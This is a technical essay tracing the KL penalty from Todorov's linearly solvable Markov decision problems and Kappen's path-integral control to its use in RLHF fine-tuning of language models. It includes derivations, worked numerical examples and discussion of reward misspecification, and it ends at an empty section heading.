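# How KL penalties passed from stochastic control to reinforcement learning from human feedback

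## What a KL penalty is and what it does to a policy

A KL penalty is an amount subtracted from a controller's or model's score for good behaviour. The amount grows as the system's probabilities move away from those of a reference system. The penalty is named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced the underlying measure of difference in 1951.

The formula appears in two fields that otherwise have little in common. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) brought it into stochastic control, the mathematics of steering robots and other systems subject to noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that, as of 2026, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward fitted to human judgements, include the same KL penalty. Because the algebra is identical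 in both fields, it can't show whether the penalty was added for the same reason. It does show what the penalty does to a system regardless of the designer's intent, which narrows the possible reasons.

### Policies, rewards and Markov decision processes

Control theory and reinforcement learning both study an agent acting on a system. At each step, the system is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the state changes, partly by chance. A policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. A reward is a number attached to each step, and the agent's task is to maximize the expected total reward.

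Lambert's example is a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is heater on or heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. One possible policy is to heat whenever the room is below 70°F. The transition probabilities describe how fast the room then warms, which depends on physics outside the thermostat's control. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Control theorists usually work with costs instead of rewards, so Todorov defines the best control law as the one with the lowest expected cumulative cost. A cost is a reward with its sign flipped, so the choice between them doesn't affect what follows.

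Chatbot training is a one-step case of this. In standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, the prompt is the state and the whole reply is a single action, which ends the episode because the reply does not determine the next prompt. Everything that follows can therefore be derived from a single choice among many possible outputs. In processes with many steps, the penalty also makes the optimality equation linear, which was Todorov's aim.

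### The divergence and the penalised optimum

Let P and Q be two probability distributions over the same outputs y. The KL divergence of P from Q, also known as relative entropy, is the average, under P, of log P minus log Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) [log P(y) − log Q(y)]

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. If P gives some output ten times the probability that Q gives it, that output contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats, weighted by how often P produces it. The divergence is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1. Minus the divergence equals Σ P(y) log[Q(y)/P(y)], which is at most Σ P(y)[Q(y)/P(y) − 1], which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when P and Q agree everywhere. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the strict sense, though engineers often call it "KL distance".

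Now let P be the policy, Q the reference and r(y) the reward for output y. The penalised objective is

J(P) = Σ P(y) r(y) − β KL(P‖Q)

The penalty coefficient β, a positive number, sets how much reward one nat of divergence costs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes it as the price of moving away from the reference. Without the second term the best policy would be trivial: always produce the output with the highest reward. With it, the best policy is a reweighted copy of the reference. Define

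Z = Σ Q(y) exp(r(y)/β)  and  T(y) = Q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

T is the exponentially tilted distribution. It multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and Z rescales the results so that they sum to one. Taking logarithms of the definition of T and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log T(y) − β log Q(y) + β log Z

Putting this into J(P), the terms in log Q cancel, leaving

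J(P) = β log Z − β KL(P‖T)

Only the last term depends on P. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the unique best policy is P = T, and its value is β log Z. This requires only that Z be finite, which is true whenever the rewards have an upper bound.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result without calculus, along with several others that textbooks usually prove separately, by using the non-negativity of KL and some rearranging. The last equation also gives the shortfall of any policy other than T. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that this shortfall is exactly the policy's scaled divergence from T (the paper writes β for what is 1/β in the notation above). Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the tilted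 form is a property of the objective and does not depend on the training algorithm. An algorithm may still fail to reach it. Nobody can enumerate every possible reply to a prompt, so for language models T is a target that training approaches by sampling.

Dymetman credits the exponential form in control theory to Todorov and, independently, to the physicist Kappen, and says that the literature on fine-tuning language models "largely rediscovered" it. If so, much of the formula's use in fine-tuning did not come from control theory. But this is a brief aside in a mathematical note, and the fine-tuning papers' own citations are better evidence of where the formula came from.

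### An example with three outputs

Suppose there are three possible outputs, A, B and C. The reference produces them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, so the best output is the rarest.

At β = 1, the tilting factors are 1 for A, e (about 2.7) for B and e³ (about 20) for C. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives weights of 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201, which sum to Z = 1.346. Dividing by Z gives optimal probabilities of about 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15. Halving β to 0.5 squares the factors, which raises C's to about 403, and C then has most of the probability.

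| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 10 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 2.84 |
| Reward alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.61 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the divergence by more than eight. β weights the divergence but does not cap it, so how far the policy moves at a given β depends on how much it can gain by moving. It also depends on the units of the reward, because only the ratio r/β enters the formula. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β, so the value of β alone is a poor guide to how strict a penalty is. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the policy.

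The bottom row shows a policy that always produces C. It earns the full reward of 3, but its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats. At β = 1 it scores 3 − 4.61 = −1.61, well below the reference's score of 0.12 and the optimum of β log Z, about 0.30. At β = 0.5 it scores 0.70, only slightly below the optimum of 0.86.

### Impossible outputs and the direction of the divergence

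Adding a fourth output, D, with a reward of 4 and a reference probability of zero would not change the optimum. D's weight is zero times exp(4/β), which is zero for every β, and it would still be zero for any other finite reward. Any policy that produces D even occasionally also has an infinite KL divergence from the reference. Optimizing with a KL penalty can therefore make rare outputs common, but it cannot introduce outputs that the reference never produces.

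In control, this restriction was deliberate. Todorov's (2014) lecture slides let the controller choose any transition probabilities, subject to a penalty, as long as events that are impossible without control remain impossible with it. The restriction is softer for language models because, as Zhao notes, they usually give every sequence of words some probability, though often an extremely small one. A reply with a reference probability of one in 10²⁰ is still possible, but making it nearly certain requires a KL divergence of about 46 nats. At β = 1, its reward would have to be about 46 points higher than that of the usual replies for it to become about as likely as they are.

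All this depends on which distribution comes first. Machine-learning papers call KL(P‖Q), with the policy first, the reverse KL, and Lambert names it as the usual penalty in RLHF. It is practical because one can estimate it by averaging log P minus log Q over the model's own samples. The forward KL, KL(Q‖P), averages over the reference's outputs instead. Between the reference and the β = 0.5 optimum in the table, the reverse KL is 2.84 nats and the forward KL is 1.48 nats.

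*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the two penalised objectives, which have quite different optima. Under a forward-KL penalty, the best policy has the form βQ(y)/(c − r(y)) wherever the reference probability is positive, with c chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. For A, B and C at β = 1, this gives roughly 0.30, 0.04 and 0.66, which is far from the reverse-KL optimum. When D is included again, it gets no probability under the reverse KL but 73.5 per cent under the forward KL, because the forward KL averages over the reference's outputs and so has no term for an output the reference does not produce. The forward penalty therefore discourages the policy from forgetting what the reference does, but adds no penalty for producing something new.

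Critics of the reverse KL usually raise the opposite weakness, that it does too little to stop a policy from narrowing. It does penalize narrowing far less than the forward KL, which is infinite if the policy drops any reference output. But the penalty for collapsing onto C is still 4.61 nats, because the term for C remains in the sum. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, correctly notes that an output the policy has dropped contributes exactly zero to the reverse KL, but it goes too far in concluding that a policy can collapse onto a single kind of output "without penalty". The exact optimum also keeps every output that the reference contains.

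Which direction works better is partly an empirical question. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared penalties in the two directions while training a small language model on mathematical reasoning, and the reverse KL performed better. The paper suggests that the forward KL kept the model's outputs more varied than mathematics requires, but a result from one small model is weak evidence for a general rule. The forward KL is the better choice when the second distribution is a target to imitate and gives some outputs zero probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a target that contains only correct answers. If a network gives any probability to a wrong answer, its reverse KL from that target is infinite whatever the value of β, while the forward KL remains finite.

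### What the formula leaves open

The derivation takes Q and r as given and does not specify where they come from. Two people can therefore write down the same objective but be doing different things, and three questions distinguish the cases.

In Todorov's control problems, the reference is the passive dynamics, meaning the way the system moves when nothing controls it. In RLHF, it is usually an earlier version of the same model. A zero probability in the passive dynamics means that a transition is physically impossible, but a near-zero probability in a language model may only reflect a gap in its training data, and the penalty can keep that probability low anyway.

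Whether a KL penalty helps or hurts depends on how accurate the reward r is, and the formula contains no information about that. Suppose that the 3 for output C is an error, and that people who looked at C carefully would give it −1. By their standard, the reference is worth 0.08, the optimum at β = 10 about 0.085, the optimum at β = 1 only 0.03, and the optimum at β = 0.5 is worth −0.60. Lowering β from 10 to 1 and then to 0.5 looked like an improvement in the table but made the policy worse, whereas at β = 10 the error in the reward does no harm. If the 3 is correct, the same high β only holds the policy back from the best output.

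A KL penalty yields a closed-form solution, keeps the policy close to the reference and limits how strongly the policy can be optimised for the reward. It has all these effects at once, wanted or not, so we need an author's stated reasons to know which were intended. For language models, Zhao names two roles: keeping the policy where the reward model has training data and the language is known to be sound, and restraining how far optimisation moves it. Todorov's abstract mentions neither role. It describes the KL cost as making the minimisation convex and letting one compute the optimal controls analytically once the optimal value function is known.

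## Linearly solvable decision problems: a control cost chosen to make the mathematics easy

The exponentially tilted distribution is the exact solution for a single choice, but a robot or an internet router makes many choices in a row, and each one changes the state from which the next one starts. In 2006 Todorov extended the solution to sequences of choices, for a class of problems he called linearly solvable. These problems are usually abbreviated as LMDPs, for linearly solvable Markov decision processes.

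### Why sequences of choices are hard

Suppose an agent pays a cost at every step until it reaches a goal state, where the process stops. The optimal cost-to-go, v(i), is the lowest expected total cost from state i onward. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(i) = min over a of { ℓ(i, a) + Σ_j p(j | i, a) v(j) }

Here ℓ(i, a) is the immediate cost of action a in state i, and p(j | i, a) is the probability that the action leads to state j. An agent that knew v could act optimally by looking one step ahead. But v appears on both sides of the equation with a minimum over actions in between, so the best action in one state depends on the best actions in all the states that could follow.

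Two standard methods get around this by iteration. Value iteration puts a guess for v into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats until the values stop changing. Policy iteration fixes a policy, solves a set of linear equations for its costs, improves the policy, and repeats. Both methods repeatedly compare the actions in each state. Todorov wrote that for a generic problem, the Bellman equation is about as far as one can get analytically.

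### The construction

His first step was to change what counts as an action. He started from an uncontrolled Markov chain, which moves from state i to state j with probability p_ij when nobody intervenes. These probabilities are the passive dynamics. The controller has no list of actions to pick from. It chooses a real number u_j for each possible next state, and the transition probabilities become

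π_ij = p_ij exp(u_j)

The controller can choose any new transition probabilities, as long as they sum to one and a transition with p_ij = 0 stays impossible.

Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, note that a controller that paid nothing for this would simply put all the probability on the lowest-cost state. So the second step was to charge for it. The cost of each step is

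q(i) + KL(π_i‖p_i) = q(i) + Σ_j π_ij u_j

where π_i and p_i are the controlled and passive distributions over next states. The state cost q(i) can be any non-negative function that is zero at the goal. The two sides are equal because log(π_ij/p_ij) is just u_j.

In Todorov's economic interpretation of this cost, the chain prefers its passive behaviour but "can be paid to behave" differently. Before each transition, the controller sets a price u_j for every possible next state j. If the chain moves to state k, the controller pays u_k, or receives money if u_k is negative. The KL divergence is the controller's expected payment.

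Todorov fixed the penalty coefficient β at 1, so a designer who wants tighter or looser control rescales the state cost q instead. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, likewise describe a control cost whose form is fixed and a state cost that can be arbitrary.

### From the Bellman equation to a linear one

With this cost, the Bellman equation becomes

v(i) = q(i) + min over π_i of { KL(π_i‖p_i) + Σ_j π_ij v(j) }

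The expression in braces is the one-step penalised objective with its sign flipped. The passive distribution p_i is the reference, −v(j) is the reward for landing in j, and β is 1. Its minimum is therefore −log Σ_j p_ij exp(−v(j)), and the tilted distribution attains it. (Todorov derived this with Lagrange multipliers, but the answer is the same.) Now define

z(i) = exp(−v(i))

The optimal transition rule is then

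π*_ij = p_ij z(j) / Σ_k p_ik z(k)

and the Bellman equation reads v(i) = q(i) − log Σ_j p_ij z(j). Changing the sign of both sides and exponentiating gives

z(i) = exp(−q(i)) Σ_j p_ij z(j)

In matrix form this is z = exp(−q) P z, where exp(−q) is a diagonal matrix. The equation no longer contains a minimum and is linear in z. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, named z the desirability function because it is large where the cost-to-go is small.

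At a goal state with no final cost, z equals 1. The other states give one linear equation each, and a standard solver can solve them. Another method, Z-iteration, starts with z equal to 1 everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equations. Todorov proved that it always converges, and in simulations on randomly generated problems the number of iterations did not grow systematically with the number of states. Policy iteration has to solve a linear system of similar size for every policy it tries. According to Todorov, solving the whole LMDP takes as much computation as half a step of policy iteration.

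The same trick works when the process runs for a fixed number of steps and when the aim is to minimise the average cost per step. When future costs are discounted, the equation is no longer linear, because it contains z raised to the power of the discount factor. Todorov still found that the iteration converged quickly.

### A chain with two states

Take a chain with states 1 and 2 and a goal. From state 1 the passive walk stays put or moves to state 2, with probability 1/2 each. From state 2 it moves back to state 1 or on to the goal, again with probability 1/2 each. Every step outside the goal costs q = 1. The linear equations are

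z(1) = e⁻¹ [½ z(1) + ½ z(2)]  and  z(2) = e⁻¹ [½ z(1) + ½]

The solution is z(1) ≈ 0.043 and z(2) ≈ 0.192, which correspond to costs-to-go of about 3.14 and 1.65. Under the transition rule, the probability of moving forward is 0.192/(0.043 + 0.192) ≈ 0.82 from state 1 and 1/(1 + 0.043) ≈ 0.96 from state 2. Z-iteration gets within 0.001 of both values in seven rounds.

| Policy | Forward from 1 | Forward from 2 | Expected steps from 1 | Expected control cost | Total |
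|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive walk | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Always forward | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 3.39 |
| Optimum | 0.82 | 0.96 | 2.32 | 0.82 | 3.14 |

Always moving forward is fastest, but each forced step has a control cost of log 2, or about 0.69. The optimal policy allows some wasted steps to reduce the control cost. In state 1, that cost is 0.49 when the chain moves forward and −1.00 when it stays, for an expected cost of 0.22. The policy favors forward moves more strongly in state 2, where a wrong move loses more progress.

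### Shortest paths

LMDPs would be of limited interest if they solved only problems designed as LMDPs, so much of the 2006 paper uses them to approximate ordinary problems, starting with the shortest path from each node of a network to a destination.

The passive dynamics are a random walk on the network, and each step taken before reaching the destination adds a state cost of ρ. The optimal cost-to-go v(i) therefore combines ρ times the path length with control costs. The control cost of a transition is at most minus the logarithm of its passive probability, because the controller cannot raise a probability above 1. As ρ grows, the state costs dominate and v(i)/ρ approaches the length of the shortest path. In the two-state chain with ρ = 40, v(1)/40 is about 2.03, which rounds down to the correct length of 2.

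On a small grid, Todorov found that ρ = 50 gave every shortest path length correctly after rounding down. With ρ = 1, the estimates were too large but almost proportional to the true lengths (R² = 0.997, where 1 would be an exact linear relationship). He argued that in a sparse network with n nodes, the method's running time grows in proportion to n, while that of Dijkstra's algorithm, the usual choice, grows in proportion to n log n.

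In the 2009 paper, Todorov tested his method on a map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. With ρ = 40, it recovered all the path lengths, which ranged from 1 to 15, about five times faster than a dynamic-programming solution that he had optimised equally. He had not yet compared the method thoroughly with dedicated shortest-path algorithms, so the speed-up is promising but does not show that it beats the best alternative.

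Computer arithmetic also limits how large ρ can be. The desirability of a node 15 steps away is about exp(−600), or 10⁻²⁶¹, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers below roughly 10⁻³⁰⁸ to zero or loses precision on them. Todorov tested ten values of ρ between 25 and 70, with 500 random sets of destinations for each, and found a comfortable range with neither approximation errors nor numbers rounded to zero.

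### Embedding ordinary decision problems

An ordinary decision problem has a fixed list of actions, each with its own cost and transition probabilities. To approximate one, Todorov looked for an LMDP in which each of those actions would have the same cost as before. For every state i and action a, he required

q(i) + KL(p(· | i, a)‖p_i) = ℓ(i, a)

The unknowns are the state cost q(i) and the passive distribution p_i. The equations are linear in q(i) and the logarithms of p_i, and they generally have a solution if the state has no more actions than possible next states. The resulting passive dynamics are chosen to make the costs match and need not describe how the system moves without control.

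His test was a grid with obstacles and two goal states. Each action moved the agent to its intended neighbour with probability 0.8 and spread the remaining 0.2 over the other reachable squares. Action costs were random numbers between 1 and 10. The optimal values in the original problem and in the LMDP had an R² of 0.986. The LMDP's values were lower, as expected, because its controller can also choose any distribution between or beyond those of the listed actions.

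A high R² shows that the two sets of values rise and fall together, but it does not directly show that the resulting decisions are good. In the 2009 paper, Todorov tested the decisions on a machine-repair problem with 100 levels of wear, 50 time steps and ten possible levels of repair spending. He solved the LMDP, replaced each optimal distribution with the nearest real action, and measured the cost of the resulting policy. It was 0.9 per cent above the true optimum, whereas the cost of a random policy was 64 per cent above it. He had no theoretical bound on the error, so these results support the method only on problems like the ones he tried.

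### Z-learning

The linear equation also yields a learning rule for an agent that does not know p or q. The sum Σ_j p_ij z(j) is just the average of z at the next state when the chain runs uncontrolled. An agent that watches the passive chain move from i to j, and sees the state cost q(i), can therefore update its estimate by

ẑ(i) ← (1 − η) ẑ(i) + η exp(−q(i)) ẑ(j)

where η is a learning rate that shrinks over time. This is Z-learning. Its better-known rival, Q-learning, stores a value for every pair of state and action and takes a minimum over actions in each update. Z-learning stores one value per state and takes no minimum. It learns the optimal costs while the agent merely drifts.

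To compare the two algorithms fairly, Todorov needed two problems with the same solution. He first solved a grid-world LMDP. He then built an ordinary problem in which one action per state reproduced the optimal transition probabilities at the same cost, and the other actions permuted those probabilities. He ran both algorithms under the same random policy and tuned their learning rates separately. They converged equally fast on a small grid, but Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one.

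In 2009 Todorov repeated the comparison with policies that mostly exploited what the algorithm had learned so far. Both algorithms did better, and Z-learning kept its lead. But the greedy version of Z-learning no longer samples from the passive dynamics, and correcting for this requires knowing them. Both comparisons also used problems with exactly the structure that Z-learning assumes and Q-learning does not use, so they measure how much a learner gains from using that structure when it is present.

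### Combining solutions

Because the equation is linear, sums of solutions are also solutions. Todorov's 2009 paper uses this to build new controllers out of old ones. Take several problems with the same passive dynamics and the same running cost q, but different final costs g_k at the states where the process ends. Let z_k be their desirability functions. If a new problem has a final cost g that satisfies

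exp(−g) = Σ_k w_k exp(−g_k)

for some non-negative weights w_k, then its desirability function is Σ_k w_k z_k. No further optimisation is necessary. In each state, the new optimal policy is a mixture of the old ones, with weights proportional to w_k z_k(i).

Suppose a robot can leave a building by either of two doors. One desirability function describes the task of leaving by door A, with an infinite final cost at door B, and another describes the reverse. If either door will do, the desirability function is the sum of the two. At a position where the cost-to-go is 3 with either door alone, it is 3 − log 2, or about 2.3, with both available. A second way to succeed lowers the cost even when it is no shorter than the first, because the controller needs to interfere less. Todorov describes this property as a preference for error tolerance, and ordinary shortest-path costs don't have it.

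Because this property applies only to differences in final costs, the solutions of two problems with different running costs generally cannot be added up. A controller for "reach the door" therefore cannot be combined in this way with one for "avoid the wet floor on the way". Dvijotham and Todorov cite work that used the property, despite this restriction, to animate computer-generated characters.

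### Why he chose the KL divergence

In the introduction to his 2006 paper, Todorov writes that linear methods and convex optimisation had made many hard problems easier but had not yet had much effect on reinforcement learning. This, he says, "motivates the search for more tractable problem formulations". In the supplement to *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, he states that the goal was a class of problems in which an analytical solution could replace the exhaustive search over actions.

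Todorov also argued that the KL divergence is the most natural way to measure a difference between distributions, and later that it is a sensible measure of control energy. But Dvijotham and Todorov's account of the history suggests that the search for linearity came first. Earlier work had already made certain continuous-time control problems linear, and Todorov asked whether there were linearly solvable problems with arbitrary dynamics. The KL cost made such problems possible. The minimisation formula at the centre of this approach had already been used in Bayesian statistics, though Dvijotham and Todorov didn't know this when they introduced it.

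Todorov's use of the penalty also suggests that he chose it for mathematical convenience. In his shortest-path method, the control cost is a source of error, so he made ρ as large as the arithmetic allowed to ensure that this cost would hardly matter. This would be reckless for a designer who suspected that the state cost q was wrong and wanted the penalty to hold the controller back. Todorov does not consider that possibility in the 2006 paper. He takes the state cost as given and defines the best controller as the one that minimises it together with the control cost.

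Later work on LMDPs assumed less knowledge of q but still took q to be the correct state cost. One application in the 2009 paper infers q from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. Neu and Gómez (2017), in *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, let the state costs change arbitrarily from round to round and reveal them only after the controller has acted. Their algorithm plays the policy that would have been optimal for the average of past costs. Its regret, or excess cost over the best fixed policy in hindsight, grows only as the square of log T over T rounds, compared with roughly T^(3/4) in the best earlier result. The KL cost helps because it makes the optimal policy change smoothly as q changes, so a few new observations can't change the policy much. This smoothness limits the effect of unexpected costs, but it doesn't protect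 against a badly specified goal, since the revealed costs are still taken to be the true ones.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, note that the penalty can describe a real cost, as when a rocket burns fuel to depart from the path gravity would give it, or serve as a device for approximating a problem that has no such cost. They take the second view in a model of how the brain plans. On a decision tree seven levels deep, with two branches at each point and random costs, their version of the LMDP found paths with near-optimal average cost. The approximation also leaves a bias toward the default policy, which they propose could explain some habits and slips of action.

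### Other divergences that keep the equation linear

If tractability was the reason for the KL divergence, it is worth asking whether anything else would have served. Dvijotham and Todorov showed that a whole family would, provided the objective changes too. Their controller minimises

(1/α) log E[exp(α × total cost)]

instead of the expected total cost. For small α this is roughly the expected cost plus a term proportional to α times its variance. A positive α makes the controller risk-averse and a negative α makes it risk-seeking. The control cost becomes a Rényi divergence, which in their scaling is

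D_α(p_i‖π_i) = log[Σ_j p_ij^α π_ij^(1−α)] / (α(α − 1))

As α goes to 0, this divergence becomes KL(π_i‖p_i), which gives the original LMDP. At α = 1 it is the reverse divergence, KL(p_i‖π_i). For every α except 1, the function exp((α − 1)v) satisfies a linear equation, and at α = 1 the equation is linear in v itself. The optimal policy is always proportional to the passive probabilities times exp(−v), where v depends on α.

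In the two-state chain, setting α = 1 raises the probability of moving forward from 0.82 to 0.88 in state 1 and from 0.96 to 0.998 in state 2. A controller that avoids variable costs accepts less risk of wandering. In Dvijotham and Todorov's own experiment, a point mass moved over terrain with two hills, where higher positions were better. One hill was taller but steeper, so a small disturbance could knock the mass off it. With α = −0.1 the controller favoured the taller hill, with α = 0.1 it stayed on the shorter, broader one, and with α = 0 it split its time about evenly between them.

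Within this family, linearity singles out the KL divergence when the controller minimizes expected cost alone, which is the standard objective and the one Todorov started from, but it does not do so in general.

### What the controller must be able to do

The construction assumes that the controller can set transition probabilities directly. In most machines, however, the controller can only choose among a few commands, and physics determines the distribution over next states that each command produces. A thermostat, for example, can switch a heater on, but it cannot set the probability that the room will warm by one degree to 30 per cent.

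The assumption is harmless when each action determines the next state, because choosing probabilities over actions is then the same as choosing transition probabilities. Piray and Daw start from this case, which fits both a person walking through a maze and a program that writes text one symbol at a time.

The problem is more serious when the world adds noise of its own. Dvijotham and Todorov say the key restriction is that controls and noise must be interchangeable, meaning that whatever the controller can do could also happen by chance, and vice versa. A car in a crosswind violates this restriction if its controller operates only the engine, because the wind pushes the car sideways and the engine can neither cause nor prevent that. An LMDP controller could make the sideways gusts less likely by accepting a higher KL cost, so its optimal plan would rely on an ability the car doesn't have.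 Todorov considered this a more significant limitation than the KL cost itself.

The size of the noise also determines the control cost. Making a transition certain costs 6.9 if its passive probability is one in a thousand and 13.8 if it is one in a million, whether or not the second transition takes the real machine twice as much energy. Raising the state costs can compensate, but only until the desirabilities become too small to compute.

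Kinjo, Uchibe and Doya (2013) ran into several of these issues when they put the method on a physical robot. They report in *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* that researchers had previously tested the desirability-function approach only in simulation. Their wheeled robot had to drive up to a battery pack that it saw through a camera. It had no model of its own dynamics, so it first moved at random to collect data, and the team fitted a model to that data. They set the noise level by hand and treated it as a setting for how much the robot explores, although in the theory it also determines the cost of control.

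With a linear model and a quadratic state cost, the LMDP controller matched the standard optimal controller for such problems. With a non-quadratic cost, the linear model did better than a more elaborate model. The robot chose only its two wheel velocities, which shift the distribution over next states without changing its shape, so it did not choose transition probabilities freely. This form of control is the continuous-time version of the theory, which Kappen published in 2005.

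## Path-integral control: effort, noise and relative entropy

Todorov looked for a control cost that would make the Bellman equation linear. Kappen, working independently, started from a cost engineers already used, the square of the control force, and found that the equation became linear if the noise met a certain condition. Kappen's original derivation does not use the KL divergence, but the divergence is implicit in the quadratic cost. Pushing a noisy system changes the probabilities of its paths, and the KL divergence between the new and original path distributions is proportional to the effort.

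### Kappen's control problem

Let x be the state of a machine, for instance the sideways position of a robot. In the problem that Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, sets out, the state changes over a short time dt by

dx = [b(x, t) + u] dt + dξ

Here b is the drift, meaning the motion without control or noise, u is the control, and dξ is a random kick with mean zero and variance σ² dt. The drift can be any function, so the uncontrolled motion can be as complicated as the designer likes, but the control has to enter by simple addition. The controller minimises the expected value of

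φ(x(T)) + ∫ [V(x, t) + ½ R u²] dt

The end cost φ and the state cost V are arbitrary. The number R is the price of effort.

In continuous time, the Bellman equation becomes a partial differential equation for the optimal cost-to-go v(x, t), known as the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

−∂v/∂t = min over u of { ½ R u² + V + (b + u) ∂v/∂x + ½ σ² ∂²v/∂x² }

The minimum is at u = −(1/R) ∂v/∂x. The best control pushes the state towards lower cost-to-go, harder where the slope is steep and more gently when the penalty on effort, R, is large. Substituting this control into the equation leaves a term with the square of the slope, −(1/2R)(∂v/∂x)², so the equation is nonlinear. The usual numerical method covers the state space with a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a six-jointed arm needs 10¹² grid points for its joint angles alone.

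### The logarithmic transformation

Kappen replaced v by a new function z, defined by v = −β log z, where β is a constant still to be chosen. The squared slope of v then becomes a multiple of the squared ratio (∂z/∂x)²/z². The noise term ½σ² ∂²v/∂x² produces the same ratio with the opposite sign. The coefficients are −β²/2R and +βσ²/2, which cancel if

β = Rσ²

What remains is linear in z:

−∂z/∂t = −(V/β) z + b ∂z/∂x + ½ σ² ∂²z/∂x²

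This z is the continuous-time counterpart of Todorov's desirability function. (Kappen writes ψ for z and λ for β.)

Kappen traced the substitution to Schrödinger's work in the early days of quantum mechanics and credited Wendell Fleming with first using it in control theory, in 1978. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) also lists earlier physicists who had tried to derive quantum mechanics from random motion, beginning with Edward Nelson in 1966. According to Dvijotham and Todorov, the earlier results remained a mathematical curiosity for over 30 years, and nobody used them to solve control problems. Kappen's contribution was to turn the equation into a method of computation.

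In one dimension, a suitable β always exists. With several dimensions, σ² becomes a matrix of noise variances ν, R becomes a matrix of effort prices, and a further matrix B describes how the controls act on the state. The squared terms cancel only if a single number β satisfies

ν = β B R⁻¹ Bᵀ

This is the continuous-time form of the LMDP requirement that noise and control be interchangeable. As Kappen explains in his longer 2005 paper, *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, control must be penalized lightly in noisy directions and heavily in quiet ones, and no control is allowed in a direction without noise. Some machines meet this condition naturally. For example, a force on a moving mass changes its velocity directly and its position only through the velocity, so the condition holds if the random disturbances are also forces. The condition fails if two motors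 use the same energy for the same push but one has twice the noise variance, because it requires effort at the noisier motor to be penalized half as much.

### Why effort is a KL divergence

Divide time into short steps of length h. Without control, the next state has a normal distribution with mean x + hb and variance hσ². A constant push u during the step moves the mean by hu and leaves the variance alone. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance, so

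KL(controlled‖passive) = (hu)² / (2hσ²) = hu² / (2σ²)

Summed over the steps, the relative entropy is the integral of u²/2σ². Multiplying it by β = Rσ² gives the integral of ½Ru², which is Kappen's effort cost. So β is again the penalty coefficient, and here it converts nats into units of effort.

A push of u = 2 for one unit of time, against noise with σ² = 1, has a relative entropy of 2 nats. If σ² falls to 0.25, the same push has a relative entropy of 8 nats, because the weaker noise is much less likely to produce the same displacement by itself. The motor uses no more energy than before. Kappen's β also falls by a factor of four, so the effort penalty stays the same, whereas in an LMDP with β fixed at 1 the penalty quadruples.

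Dvijotham and Todorov checked that the discrete theory agrees with the continuous one. They report that an LMDP controller's extra freedom to reshape the distribution over next states makes no difference to the optimal control as the time step shrinks to zero.

Here the penalty has a physical meaning that it lacked in Todorov's shortest-path problems. Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen (2014), in *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, point out that the KL cost reduces to a quadratic energy cost, a common choice for energy-efficient or smooth movement. They use this to justify learning the passive dynamics from a robot driven by normally distributed random commands. The size of those commands is a free parameter, so the reference dynamics in their experiments depend on an engineer's choice as well as on the robot's physics. If the commands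 are too small, the robot visits little of its state space, and if they are too large, the learned model permits unrealistic movements.

### Computing a control by sampling

Because the equation for z is linear, its solution is an average over uncontrolled paths:

z(x, t) = E[exp(−S/β)]

S is the end cost of a path plus the state costs along it. Effort does not appear in S because the paths are uncontrolled. Physicists call an average of this kind, taken over every possible path, a path integral, which gave the method its name. It leads to a simple algorithm:

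1. From the current state, simulate many paths with the control switched off and the noise on.
2. Add up the cost S of each path and give the path a weight of exp(−S/β).
3. Take the weighted average of the random kicks with which the paths began, and divide it by the length of the time step. The result is the control.
4. Apply this control for one time step, then start again from the new state.

Suppose that four simulated paths begin with kicks of +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 and have total costs of 1, 2, 4 and 5. With β = 1, the weighted average kick is about +0.16, close to the +0.2 kick of the lowest-cost path. With β = 10, it is about +0.02, because the weights are almost equal and the kicks nearly cancel. The calculation doesn't require derivatives of the costs or a grid over the state space.

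Kappen's version of the algorithm randomly removes paths during the simulation, at a rate of V/β, and weights the remaining paths only by their end cost. This gives the same answer on average.

### Noise changes the best plan

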